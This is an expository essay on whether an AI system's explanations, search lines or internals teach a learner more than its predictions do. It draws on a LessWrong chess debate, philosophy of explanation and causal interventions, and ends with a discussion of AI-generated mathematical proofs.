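# Whether explanations carry information beyond predictions when learning from AI systems

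## Same moves, different reasons

People learn from AI systems, and so do other AI systems. Chess players study the moves that engines recommend, and engineers train small language models on text written by larger ones. The learner always gets the system's answers, and often also gets scores for the options the system rejected, a record of its search, a paragraph of reasons, or a look at the numbers inside it. Does this extra material teach anything that enough answers would not? Philosophers of science have long argued over a version of this question, about theories that make the same predictions but describe the world differently. Machine learning has made the question practical, because records and reasons take effort to produce and may be wrong.

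A prediction here is any answer from a system that someone can score against the facts, such as a recommended move, a label on a photograph or a probability of rain. An explanation is an account of either why the answer is right or what produced it, and these two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse.

In 2011, two users of the internet forum LessWrong argued about this question in terms of chess. One, curi, followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by guessing and then criticising the guesses. The other, benelliott, defended a Bayesian view, in which knowing about the world means assigning probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. benelliott had claimed that if two theories predict the same things, he will fare equally well whichever is true.

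curi answered with a thought experiment. Give the white pieces to a strong human and to a chess program, and play the same replies against both. Suppose they choose the same move every time, so that the two games come out identical. Now collect whatever each of them can offer about why it moved as it did. The program prints its search lines, the continuations it examined at each turn with an evaluation of where each one leads. The human says that he feared for his queenside (the half of the board where the queens start) and decided he had better win quickly on the other wing. Or he says that he saw his pawns getting stuck on dark squares and so swapped a bishop for a knight.

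Search lines settle a student's particular doubts. They can show him, for example, that he shouldn't take a pawn because the opponent's reply wins a rook four moves later. If he keeps overlooking the opponent's replies, this is exactly the practice he needs. The human's remark settles no such doubt, but it gives the student something to look for in the next game, where none of those lines will come up again. curi concluded only that both kinds of information help in different ways, and that one may be worth far more than the other to a person with particular weaknesses.

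### Equal outputs, unequal procedures

Two players can produce identical games and still choose different moves in other positions. White makes perhaps forty decisions in a game of ordinary length, and the players might differ on the forty-first. Input-output equivalence is a much stronger relation, because it requires two systems to give the same output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

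Cognitive scientists call this weak equivalence and distinguish it from strong equivalence. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) attribute the distinction to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, citing his *Psychological Explanation* (1968). The philosopher David Buller, who cites the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn for the distinction, defines it exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states also match one to one, so that whenever the first passes from one state to another, the second passes between the corresponding states.

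Buller's worked example starts with a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then returns 126 for the input 6. An observer who had stopped at five would have concluded that the machine repeats whatever number it receives. A rule that fits all six cases is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

where the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The rule goes on to predict 727 for 7 and 2528 for 8, and suppose the machine obliges. Then the programmer reveals that the last step really adds 2n − n, where the rule adds n. No output will ever betray the difference, yet the machine goes through a step that the simpler rule leaves out. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who invented the case, was inclined to accept both rules as explanations of what the computer does. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens between input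 and output, and that at most one is true.

Buller seems right about that, but the example also shows how little it can matter. A student of arithmetic who discovers the detour through 2n learns something about the machine but nothing about numbers. So a difference in procedure is not by itself useful to a learner, and most of the problem is working out which differences are.

Whether two systems behave identically also depends on what counts as output. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and two seconds later asked whether a given digit had been on it. People would give the same yes-or-no answers whether they stopped searching when they found the digit or went on to the end of the list, but their response times would differ. The response times rose with the length of the list and did not depend on the digit's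 position in it, which suggests that people scanned the whole list every time. Anyone who claims that two systems behave identically should therefore say what they measured.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 article by the philosopher Ned Block, gives an extreme example of the gap between output and procedure. Block starts with every conversation that a person could type in an hour, a finite set because English has finitely many words. A large team of programmers picks out and records all the conversations in which one party talks sense throughout, perhaps by deciding what a particular person would say at each point. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. At the next turn it searches again with the longer opening. The machine will reply sensibly to anything, but a programmer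 thought of any clever pun it makes, and Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block himself raises the objection that his lookup machine would be too large to build. By a rough count, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's talk uses about a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That answer serves his purpose, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what real teachers can offer. No real system can handle that many inputs by looking them up, so it must use some shorter procedure, which might be worth learning.

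His other case doesn't require an impossible tape. Jones, who has no gift for chess, plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Every move Jones makes is a grandmaster's move. But when he castles, he does so only because the grandmaster at the other board did, not because he has any of the good reasons for castling.

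### What a learner can receive

Between Jones and a patient tutor lie several grades of help. Suppose that the move in question is the exchange of the bishop for a knight. In rising order, a student might receive:

1. The bare answer: exchange the bishop.
2. Scores for the alternatives. Exchanging is worth half a pawn to White, say, retreating is nearly as good, and pushing the pawn in front of the king loses.
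3. Search lines, which show the reply that refutes the pawn push and the position that the engine expects after the exchange.
4. Stated reasons, an account in words, such as the remark about pawns on dark squares.
5. Access to the internals: the program's code and the rules by which it evaluates a position, or, for a neural network, the numerical activity inside it as it chooses.

The order is rough. Scores contain the bare answer, since the recommended move is the one with the best score, and search lines with evaluations contain most of the information in the scores. Stated reasons do not contain the search lines. A person or system produces them in addition, and they can be false even when everything else on the list is accurate. The internals in principle contain whatever determined the move, though perhaps in a form that no student could use. Block imagines another machine that takes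 part in a philosophical conversation by computing the path of every particle in a philosopher's body. Someone with complete access to this machine would see the particles' paths, but would need to do much more work to find any arguments in them.

Part of the disagreement between curi and benelliott is about which items on this list count as predictions. If only the bare answer counts, then predictions leave something out, because two engines can recommend the same move and disagree about whether the runner-up loses. But a score is itself a prediction about how the game will go, and a search line is a set of predictions about positions that have not arisen yet. benelliott went further and treated the human's fear for his queenside as one more belief with a probability attached. If the word is used that broadly, the claim that predictions contain everything is close to true by definition.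 The interesting question falls between these two definitions, and is whether reasons or internals would still add something for a learner who can ask for as many scored answers as he likes, on any position he likes.

### True of chess, true of the player

The exchange of bishop for knight has two different explanations. One is about the subject, chess. A bishop moves diagonally, so it never leaves the colour it starts on. If White's own pawns are stuck on dark squares, they will block his dark-squared bishop for the rest of the game, whereas a knight can jump over them. White is therefore giving up a piece that is about to lose value for one that is about to gain it. This explanation would be just as true if White had picked the move by tossing a coin.

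An explanation of the system describes what led this player to make this move. The program played the exchange because the line beginning with it had the best evaluation of those it searched. The explanation for the human's move is whatever he noticed and whatever made him choose it.

Whether a player's stated reasons are good chess is separate from whether they are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what produced the move. Perhaps the player traded out of habit and worked out the explanation about dark squares when somebody asked him. His reasons then teach good chess but are not faithful. Or perhaps he traded because he expected the pawns to stay stuck, when they were about to be freed. His reasons are then faithful, but the chess in them is wrong. A student of the game can tolerate the habit but needs warning about the pawns. Somebody deciding whether to trust the player's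 judgement in other games has more cause to worry about the habit.

Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* has a simpler example of the same division. Pylyshyn asks why a pocket calculator is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. Its makers may have stored the answer in advance, which would explain the calculator's speed but not why the logarithm of 1 is zero. Block's conversation machine is the extreme case. "It found the string on the tape" explains every reply the machine gives, but nobody could learn from that how to hold a conversation.

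### What the learner is after

Whether this matters also depends on what the learner wants to do. Someone who only wants to repeat the teacher's answers on the kinds of cases the teacher has already covered needs just a list of those answers.

New cases are harder to predict from past answers alone. Pylyshyn describes a mysterious box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike nearly always comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a certain long-short pattern. An observer could write a program that reproduces this perfectly and still know almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The program will fail once the box starts sending German, while someone who knew what the spikes stood for would expect the order of the spikes to change. An observer who had also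 watched the box send German would have noticed the change too. How far more answers can substitute for understanding therefore depends on which answers the learner sees.

Another case is the learner who hopes to improve on the teacher. In the thread under curi's post *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*, curi asks benelliott to imagine choosing between black boxes that all multiply perfectly in testing. benelliott says that, speed and other side issues aside, they are all equally good. curi disagrees because one box may be harder to repair or to convert to another job, and when a fault develops, one may be off by a little while another returns random digits. Later curi supposes that one box holds a stored list and the other an algorithm with the same outputs. The better starting point for a new task depends on the task. The list might carry over where the algorithm fails, or the algorithm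 might suggest a similar one for a domain too large for any list. This is a good argument that an owner should care what is in the box. It applies to learning only if the student can get at the contents and use them, and people disagree about that at least as much as about anything else here.

There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that predictions are all there is to learn, so if two systems agree on every prediction, no other difference between them matters. The second is that explanations are a separate kind of knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment, and on this view scientists who had it would still have most of their work to do. The third is that the reasons people and machines give are poor evidence of how they reached their answers, even if those reasons explain the subject well. The fourth is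 that a system may know more than its answers reveal, and that researchers should try to read that knowledge from its internals without relying on what it says about itself.

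## The view that predictions are all there is to learn

Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for predicting and its other merits don't count for much, so scientists should keep a theory that predicts well even when it describes something that plainly does not happen. The economist Milton Friedman wrote one of the best-known defences of this attitude, *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), in answer to critics who complained that businessmen do not calculate costs and returns the way economists assume.

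Friedman's reply uses the example of leaves on a tree. He hypothesizes that they grow as if each leaf wanted all the sunlight it could get, knew the physics of light and could move at once to any vacant spot. This correctly predicts that leaves will be denser on the sunny side. Leaves do none of these things, but Friedman doesn't count that against the hypothesis. He prefers the ordinary account, in which leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory with many more predictions that could fail, not because it is more realistic.

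Friedman's expert billiard player is closer to the chess case. The player makes his shots as if he had measured the angles and solved the equations of motion. If someone asks how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out, and that he also rubs a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman sees no point in testing the hypothesis against such an answer when anyone can test it against the shots. This is good advice for someone who wants to predict where the ball will go, but an apprentice wants to learn to make the shots himself, and the equations won't help him much with that even if they predict every shot.

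### Explanation as prediction after the event

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), reached a related conclusion by asking what an explanation is. These two philosophers were not instrumentalists, since they required the statements in an explanation to be true. To explain an event, they held, is to deduce a description of it, E, from general laws L and particular circumstances C:

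L₁, …, Lᵣ and C₁, …, Cₖ, therefore E

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment before it climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass does. Someone who deduced the drop from the physical laws and the circumstances beforehand would have predicted it, and the same deduction made afterwards explains it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is adequate only if it could have served as a prediction, had someone had it in time. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

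The thesis is demanding when applied to chess. "White's bishop was going to be stuck behind his own pawns" explains the exchange only if a player could have used it, with other facts about the position, to predict that White would do better without the bishop. Later critics produced deductions that predict an event without seeming to explain it, and these are part of the case for the rival view. But even if the thesis holds, an explanation can provide more than the one prediction it was built for. A student who learns only E knows what one thermometer did, while a student who also learns the laws can work out that in iced water the column should rise for a moment before it falls. So an explanation is worth at least all the predictions a person can derive from it, which is usually far more than one.

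### Beliefs and what they lead people to expect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, turned a similar idea into advice for individual thinkers. His essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007) recommends asking of any belief what experience it leads its owner to expect. He imagines dropping a bowling ball from a roof next to a clock. Nobody directly experiences the fact that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second per second, or that the building is 120 metres high. But together these beliefs give a falling time of

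√(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds

so if the second hand is on the 12 when the ball drops, it should be on the 1 at the crash. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a student whose professor has taught him an impressive label for a famous author. The student can repeat the label in an exam, but it doesn't lead him to expect anything in particular from the author's books.

*A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (Yudkowsky, 2005) adds a scoring method. It opens with a teacher who shows her physics students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or some peculiarity of the metal, and none of them says that it looks impossible. The teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. Their explanations were worthless because they would have fit the opposite result equally well.

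Yudkowsky's remedy is to have each hypothesis divide a total probability of 1 among the possible results before anyone looks, and then to score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Suppose that one hypothesis gives 95% to the near side of a plate being warmer, while a student's vague talk of heat conduction fits either result and so amounts to 50% for each. If ten plates are all warmer on the near side, the first hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.95¹⁰, about 0.6. The vague one gave it 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, which is roughly six hundred times lower.

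This is a useful safeguard for anyone who learns from an AI system. If a paragraph of reasons would fit the opposite move equally well, it has probably taught the reader nothing about the position. The scoring rule also implies something stronger, that two explanations which always assign the same probabilities will always get the same score, however else they differ. This is the basis of benelliott's argument.

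### benelliott's argument

In *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*, benelliott describes a theory as "a compressed description of a long list of probabilities". Newton's laws could in principle be expanded into a list of what objects will do in every situation, but people state the laws because they are shorter. Mathematically, he treats a theory as a function that takes possible sequences of future events and returns numbers between 0 and 1. On this view, a function is nothing more than its outputs, so 2x and x + x are the same function, and someone who answers a problem with 2x should not lose marks for leaving out x + x.

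He then asks what difference it could make to an agent which of two theories is true, if A and B predict exactly the same things. The agent makes its decisions by expected utility, in four steps:

1. It lists the actions open to it. These don't depend on the theory.
2. It works out how probable each outcome is after each action. A and B give the same probabilities, by assumption.
3. It puts a value on each outcome. Some outcomes it wants for their own sake, whatever theory it holds. Others it wants for what they will lead to, and that is again a matter of prediction.
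4. It multiplies values by probabilities, adds them up for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

Everything that goes into the final choice is the same under A as under B, so the agent does the same thing and can expect the same results.

The steps are valid, and benelliott pointed out that none of them assumes that either theory is correct. curi was asking about a different kind of mistake, the kind people make when they misremember something. If someone compresses a file by two methods, flips one bit in each version and decompresses them, the damage will depend on the method. Two theories with the same predictions may likewise fail differently when a person misremembers them. benelliott replied that it is an empirical question which theory is shorter, quicker to use, or less likely to produce disastrous predictions after a slip, and that each such question has its own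 Bayesian answer.

He deals with the identical chess games in the same way, by denying that the players' predictions are identical. The human might think there is a 0.9 probability that his left side is too weak, and derive from that a 0.8 probability that he should move his queen there. The program, so far as it predicts anything, separately estimates the chance of winning for each possible move, and it may also arrive at 0.8 for the queen. They agree about the move but reach it through different subsidiary predictions. On this account, a student who hears about the weak left side has only received another prediction.

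curi protested that chess players don't think like this. They learn that they should control the centre because it gives their pieces more mobility, or that they should usually bring out knights before bishops because it is easier to see where the knights belong. benelliott answered that these were predictions in disguise. I​t is hard to disagree with him about the examples. A sceptical student could take a few hundred games and count how many squares each side's pieces can reach when one side holds the centre. Players may never think about probabilities while using such advice, but it still has consequences that somebody can check.

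In his last step, he says that most theories imply infinitely many predictions that nobody has written down. A human will miss nearly all of them, but a logically omniscient reasoner, one who sees at once everything that follows from what it believes, could derive them all from the theory. An explanation would then give this reasoner nothing beyond the theory's predictions.

The problem with this step is that it makes answers worthless too. Chess is a finite game with no chance or hidden information, so the rules already determine which positions are won, lost or drawn. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the rules would learn nothing about chess from an engine's recommended moves. People study engines because they can't work out everything the rules imply. It matters to them which consequences they can work out, and one statement of a theory may let them work out far more than another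 with exactly the same consequences. So although assuming omniscience may be a fair way to define what a theory contains, it can't show what a student learns from the theory.

### Predictions about research

curi had another argument for caring about the structure of a theory, which is that it guides people who are looking for the next one. His example was quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. In David Bohm's interpretation only one result happens, and particles have definite positions throughout. curi took the two to agree on every measurement that people can make. But physicists who take one of them seriously will look for a successor theory in different places from those who take the other seriously.

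benelliott said that this too was an issue of prediction, since the physicists are trying to predict which research will succeed. He would judge a theory by what it predicts about experiments and make separate predictions about research. If two theories agree on every experiment so far and point to different research, then they make different predictions about which direction will pay off, and so were never quite identical. Friedman had made room for the same thing. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, he allowed economists to prefer the more fruitful one, and he counted new lines of research as part of fruitfulness.

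curi replied that the theories don't make those predictions. A theory may suit a certain line of research because of how it is put together, without anyone having intended this or even noticed it. More generally, a fact about a theory can be phrased as a prediction without being part of what the theory predicts. benelliott disagreed, but he granted that if a theory's predictive content is only some of what follows from it, then predictive content is not all that matters. He preferred to stop talking about theories and talk about agents. What happens to an agent, he said, depends only on all of that agent's predictions and on the world it lives in.

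In this exchange, curi seems to have the stronger argument. A physicist who had only the list of experimental results on which many-worlds and Bohm's theory agree would have no grounds for expecting more from one than from the other. To form a view, he would have to look at the theories themselves. He could ask somebody who already knew which research would succeed, but he would then know only where to work, and he would still need the theory to do the research.

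### Whether the thesis is true by definition

A prediction can be a player's worry, a rule about knights, a forecast of which physicists will do well, or a claim that nobody will ever check. benelliott thought that the positivists, philosophers who dismissed untestable statements as meaningless, had gone too far. His example is the claim that a pink rhinoceros, too small for any telescope to see, rides a unicycle round the Andromeda galaxy every 42 hours. He calls this claim meaningful and very probably false.

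He is probably right about the rhinoceros, but if anything that can have a probability counts as a prediction, then so does every reason that asserts anything. The thesis that predictions are all there is to learn would then be true by definition. It would fail Yudkowsky's test, because no experiment with chess students could count against it. If students who heard reasons improved faster than students who saw only moves, benelliott could say that the first group had received more predictions.

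The version about agents also implies little about teaching. Even if a student's results depend only on his predictions and the positions he meets, he may have needed the remark about dark squares to arrive at those predictions.

The view is testable only if its holders return to defining predictions as answers that somebody can score against the facts. They can then claim that answers to enough well-chosen questions can replace any explanation. Suppose one student is told that a bishop loses value when its own pawns get stuck on squares of its colour. Another can ask an engine to score any position, but he may not ask why, because the answer would be an explanation. He might compare a dark-squared bishop with a knight when the pawns are on dark squares, then move the pawns to light squares and compare the two again. If the claim is true, some set of questions like these would let him handle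 new positions as well as the first student does.

The claim can only be about explanations of the subject, because questions about a system's outputs can't reveal everything that happens inside it. In Flanagan's example, no number of such questions would uncover the programmer's detour through 2n − n.

benelliott gives a good reason to take this view seriously for explanations of the subject being learned. He argues that only predictions can make people's beliefs depend on what is true. If an explanation of why a bishop is bad never changed what anyone expected to happen on a chessboard, no game could show that it was wrong. If it does change what people expect, someone can check those positions with the engine directly.

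But how much a student can learn from predictions depends heavily on who chooses the questions. A coach who knows about dark squares could pick four positions that are almost enough to teach the idea, but by choosing them he conveys much of the explanation. A student who has never heard of the idea must find those comparisons among all the others he could make. Even if he would eventually find them, he may need to ask far too many questions, a problem that learning theory studies.

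benelliott himself came some way towards this. He and curi had been discussing astronomy at the time when Copernicus's system still used perfect circles. benelliott could see that it was a more promising direction for research than Ptolemy's, even though Ptolemy's gave better predictions. In a later edit to the same comment in *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*, he wrote that he could see the virtue of deliberately spending time on explanations, and of keeping a record of them even when the theories they belong to predict poorly. He wanted to keep this separate from the actual business of science, where prediction should remain the target and explanations are only a means to it. That is consistent with everything else he says about agents. But a learner who doesn't yet have good predictions needs a means of getting them, and benelliott now allows that explanations can be one.

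## The view that explanations are a separate kind of knowledge

David Deutsch, whose argument curi quoted in the same debates, thinks that explanations are much more than a means to better predictions. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines that an extraterrestrial has given humanity an oracle that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. If theories are only instruments for predicting, scientists who have this oracle should have no further use for them, except as entertainment.

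Suppose these scientists want an interstellar spaceship. The oracle can predict how a test flight will go if they enter the ship's design and the details of the flight, but it won't supply the design. If it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off, they will know not to build that ship, but not what to do instead. They could try a thicker fuel tank or a different valve, though to think of these changes they would need some idea of how the ship works. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments and not theories. It would save the cost of laboratories and particle accelerators, but scientists would still have to think of something worth testing.

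Deutsch allows that for a few purposes, such as weather forecasting, predictions alone might nearly satisfy people, but only if the forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts leave things out, so forecasters also explain how they arrived at them. If wind were forecast for tomorrow, Deutsch would take more precautions if the forecasters attributed it to a distant hurricane than to a nearby area of high pressure. benelliott could answer that the hurricane is one more prediction, since it implies a chance of far worse wind if the storm changes course. A forecast that gave the probability of every wind speed at every address would let a householder prepare without being told about the hurricane. But no forecast does that, and knowing about the hurricane lets him work out many of those probabilities himself.

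### Letting the oracle do the searching

When curi quoted the oracle passage on LessWrong in 2011, another user suggested a computer that would submit every possible design to the oracle and keep the best one. This would take far too long. If a ship has a hundred parts and each part comes in ten versions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible ships. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The user's solution was for the scientists to ask the oracle what the computer would print, so that nobody would have to build it.

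This is the best reply to Deutsch because it relies on his own assumption that the oracle can predict the result of any experiment. Running a computer program is an experiment, so the oracle should be able to predict the program's printout, which in this case is a design for a working spaceship. curi wondered whether the program would ever stop, because there are infinitely many designs. The other user made the number finite by setting a maximum size for the ship and counting only designs that someone could tell apart. An oracle that answers questions about machines containing an oracle also raises a puzzle, since such a machine could ask what it was about to do and then do the opposite. But this program asks only about spaceships, so it should avoid that problem.

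curi's main answer was about the word "best". The other user proposed fixed criteria, such as how well the ship flies and how often it crashes. curi said that people have to learn what their criteria should be, and that if they make mistakes in them they won't get the best ship. A team that asked for the fastest ship that never explodes might get one that accelerates hard enough to kill the crew. The other user then offered to hand over his brain and let the machine deduce what he wanted, which sounds like a harder project than the spaceship.

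Deutsch gives another answer in his own passage, that asking the oracle a question takes work. The scientists must describe each experiment in a language the oracle accepts, and many descriptions would be too long to enter. curi added that anyone who lists "every possible design" has already assumed something about what ships are made of, and if their physics is wrong, they will search the wrong things. The other user granted this, and also that no physical machine can do everything that makes sense mathematically. He gave up the example but not the point behind it.

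Finally, Deutsch says that the physical world is already an oracle like this. Anyone who performs an experiment learns its outcome, and nobody thinks that this makes theories unnecessary. curi pointed out that the trick with the computer doesn't work on this oracle, because someone would have to build the computer and wait to find out what it would print.

These answers show that a real scientist with an oracle would still need explanations, but not that the oracle lacks anything in principle. The other user argued that people can read a theory but not an oracle, and that this matters only because they are bad at mathematics. Someone who could deduce everything would lose nothing by having the oracle instead of a theory. That may be true, but it is as little help to a real learner as benelliott's example of a logically omniscient reasoner.

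curi thought of a better way to cheat, which was to ask the oracle what the best philosophers would write if they studied philosophy for trillions of years. The predicted books would be full of explanations. So an oracle can only be free of explanations if nobody may ask it what a good teacher would say, and the line between the two kinds of knowledge isn't as clean as Deutsch's story suggests.

Chess is an unusually hard case for Deutsch's argument. The rules define success, a position takes one line to type, and an engine scores it in seconds. A player who understood nothing could win by checking every legal move with the engine. The explanation becomes useful when he has to play without the engine and needs something he can remember.

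### Changing a theory and reusing its parts

curi also argued from what people do with a theory once they have it. His comparison was with modular programs, whose parts are separate enough that a programmer can replace one, or use it in another program, without disturbing the rest. Take two programs that print identical invoices with a 20% tax. One stores the tax rate in a single place, and every calculation looks it up there. The other has 0.2 typed into forty different lines. No customer could tell from an invoice which program had printed it. Then the government raises the tax to 25%. The first programmer changes one number. The second has to find all forty, and he can't simply replace every 0.2 in the program, because some of them are discounts.

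Modular design also limits the damage from mistakes. If each part checks what it receives from the others, a fault in one is less likely to spread. curi held that theories differ in the same ways, and that a theory can be well organised without losing any accuracy. Physicists who learned classical physics did not have to start again when quantum mechanics arrived. Strictly speaking, most classical predictions are false, but universities still teach the subject, usually first, because students keep using its approaches to problems.

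benelliott thought that programs were more like buildings than like scientific theories. Scientists don't modify an old theory, he said, they replace it, and the new theory is free to take over any of the old one's predictions that were right. In that sense every theory is perfectly modular.

A person copying lines out of a list of predictions has to know which lines to copy. Suppose that two chess students have learned to trade off a bishop when their pawns get stuck on squares of its colour, but only one knows that this advice depends on the bishop never leaving its colour. The two might play the same moves in every game. If their club then changes the rules so that a bishop may also step one square sideways, the student who knows the reason can see at once that he should reconsider the advice, while the other can't tell whether it still holds.

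The weak point in curi's case is that he has no way to measure how easy a theory will be to change. He recommends looking for simplicity, clarity and modularity, but admits that people disagree about what is simpler. Even in programming, how easy a program is to change depends on the change. The program with one stored tax rate is little help if the government decides to tax food and furniture differently. When benelliott asked about a theory that is better organised but predicts slightly worse, curi said he would keep both theories, using the more accurate one for predictions and the better organised one for research. That is sensible, but the researcher still has to guess which theory will be the better starting point.

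*Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, an essay on explaining the strategies that AI systems learn, distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy from knowing why it works. A novice who learns to play the Sicilian Defence, a chess opening for Black, will probably improve, but only so far until he learns why it is effective and can adapt it to situations he didn't expect. The essay also suggests that the difference between the two kinds of knowledge shrinks as the instructions get longer. A person can use ibuprofen without knowing how it works. But if the instructions also had to cover which pains it won't help, which drugs have similar effects and how to make it, the shortest version would probably describe what the molecule does in the body. benelliott could accept this, since it treats the explanation as an efficient way to give a very large number of answers.

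### The flagpole and its shadow

None of this shows that an explanation differs in kind from a prediction, only that it is more useful to have. A famous objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's symmetry thesis tries to show the difference directly. Philosophers usually credit it to Sylvain Bromberger. A vertical flagpole of height h stands in sunlight on level ground, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

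s = h / tan θ

When the sun is at 30 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. This deduction has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim require, and it seems to explain the shadow's length.

But anyone can rearrange the equation to h = s × tan θ. A surveyor who measures the shadow and the angle can then predict, from the same law and with the same certainty, that he will find the pole to be ten metres high. The pole is that high because somebody made it that way, not because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. A deduction can therefore predict a fact perfectly without explaining it.

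The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe, answered with a story in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A man chooses the height of his tower so that its shadow will reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. Van Fraassen thinks that in this story the shadow explains the height. If he is right, the direction of the explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know, not on an extra fact that predictions leave out.

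### What would happen if things were different

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to settle cases like these. On his account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. He says X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X.

Sawing two metres off the flagpole is an intervention on its height, and it shortens the shadow from 17.3 metres to about 13.9. Someone could intervene on the shadow by piling up earth where its tip falls, which would shorten the shadow without changing the pole's height. The equation is true whichever way round it is written, but it gives correct results about interventions only when it is used to calculate the shadow from the height. Thinking about interventions also gives the right answer about the tower. Its builder would have chosen a different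 height if he had wanted the shadow to reach somewhere else, but nobody can alter the finished tower by interfering with its shadow, so his wish explains the height and the shadow itself doesn't.

Someone who thinks predictions are all there is to learn can accept most of this. A claim about what will happen to the shadow after somebody saws the pole is a prediction, and anyone can test it by sawing the pole. benelliott made a similar point when he credited Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of cause and effect, with turning questions about what might have happened into Bayesian questions of fact.

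Pearl's notation also supports part of the view that explanations are a separate kind of knowledge. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. But if someone opens the barometer and pushes the needle down, the chance of a storm doesn't change. Pearl writes the probability after such an interference as P(storm | do(low reading)), which can be quite different from the first. A perfect record of past readings and storms gives the first probability, but finding the second also requires an assumption about what causes what, or an experiment. Two people can therefore agree on every probability in the record and still disagree about what to expect when someone interferes.

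Woodward's account makes explanation a matter of prediction, but it includes predictions that a passive observer may never get to test. Deutsch's oracle predicts the results of experiments, and sawing a flagpole is an experiment, so the oracle could give every answer Woodward requires, one case at a time. Its owner would still have to think of varying the height and notice the pattern in the results. Woodward's account seems the best common ground for the two sides, because it specifies what an explanation adds to a record of observations without making the addition mysterious. Deutsch would probably want more from an explanation, such as an account of what light is.

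### What a proof adds to a theorem

Woodward's account needs some stretching to fit mathematics, where nobody can interfere with the number 7 to see what happens. But mathematicians do ask what would change if an assumption were different, and they do think that some proofs explain more than others. The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof, by induction, notes that the formula holds for n = 1, and that if it holds for n then it holds for the next number too, because

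n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

Another proof starts with one square tile. Adding three tiles in an L-shape around one corner makes a two-by-two square, adding five more makes a three-by-three square, and so on. Each L has two more tiles than the last.

Both proofs establish the theorem, but a reader has to know the formula before he can begin the first. With the second, he could have discovered the formula by playing with the tiles. He might also lay the tiles all the way round instead of in an L, adding 8 tiles, then 16, then 24, and find that 1 + 8 + 16 = 25 is a square as well.

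This became a practical issue for mathematicians in October 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI also provided versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

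A checked proof most obviously gives a reason to believe the theorem. If Deutsch's oracle announced that a conjecture was true, a proof would give no further reason to believe it, but OpenAI's model is not that reliable. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that the company removed three manuscripts the next day, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gave a lower figure of 127 problems, or about a third. OpenAI said it would add more certificates as it obtained them, which may explain the difference.

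Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but people have to judge whether that is the statement mathematicians cared about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched for the whole collection. This is easier to check for some results, such as one manuscript's claim that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this claim is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

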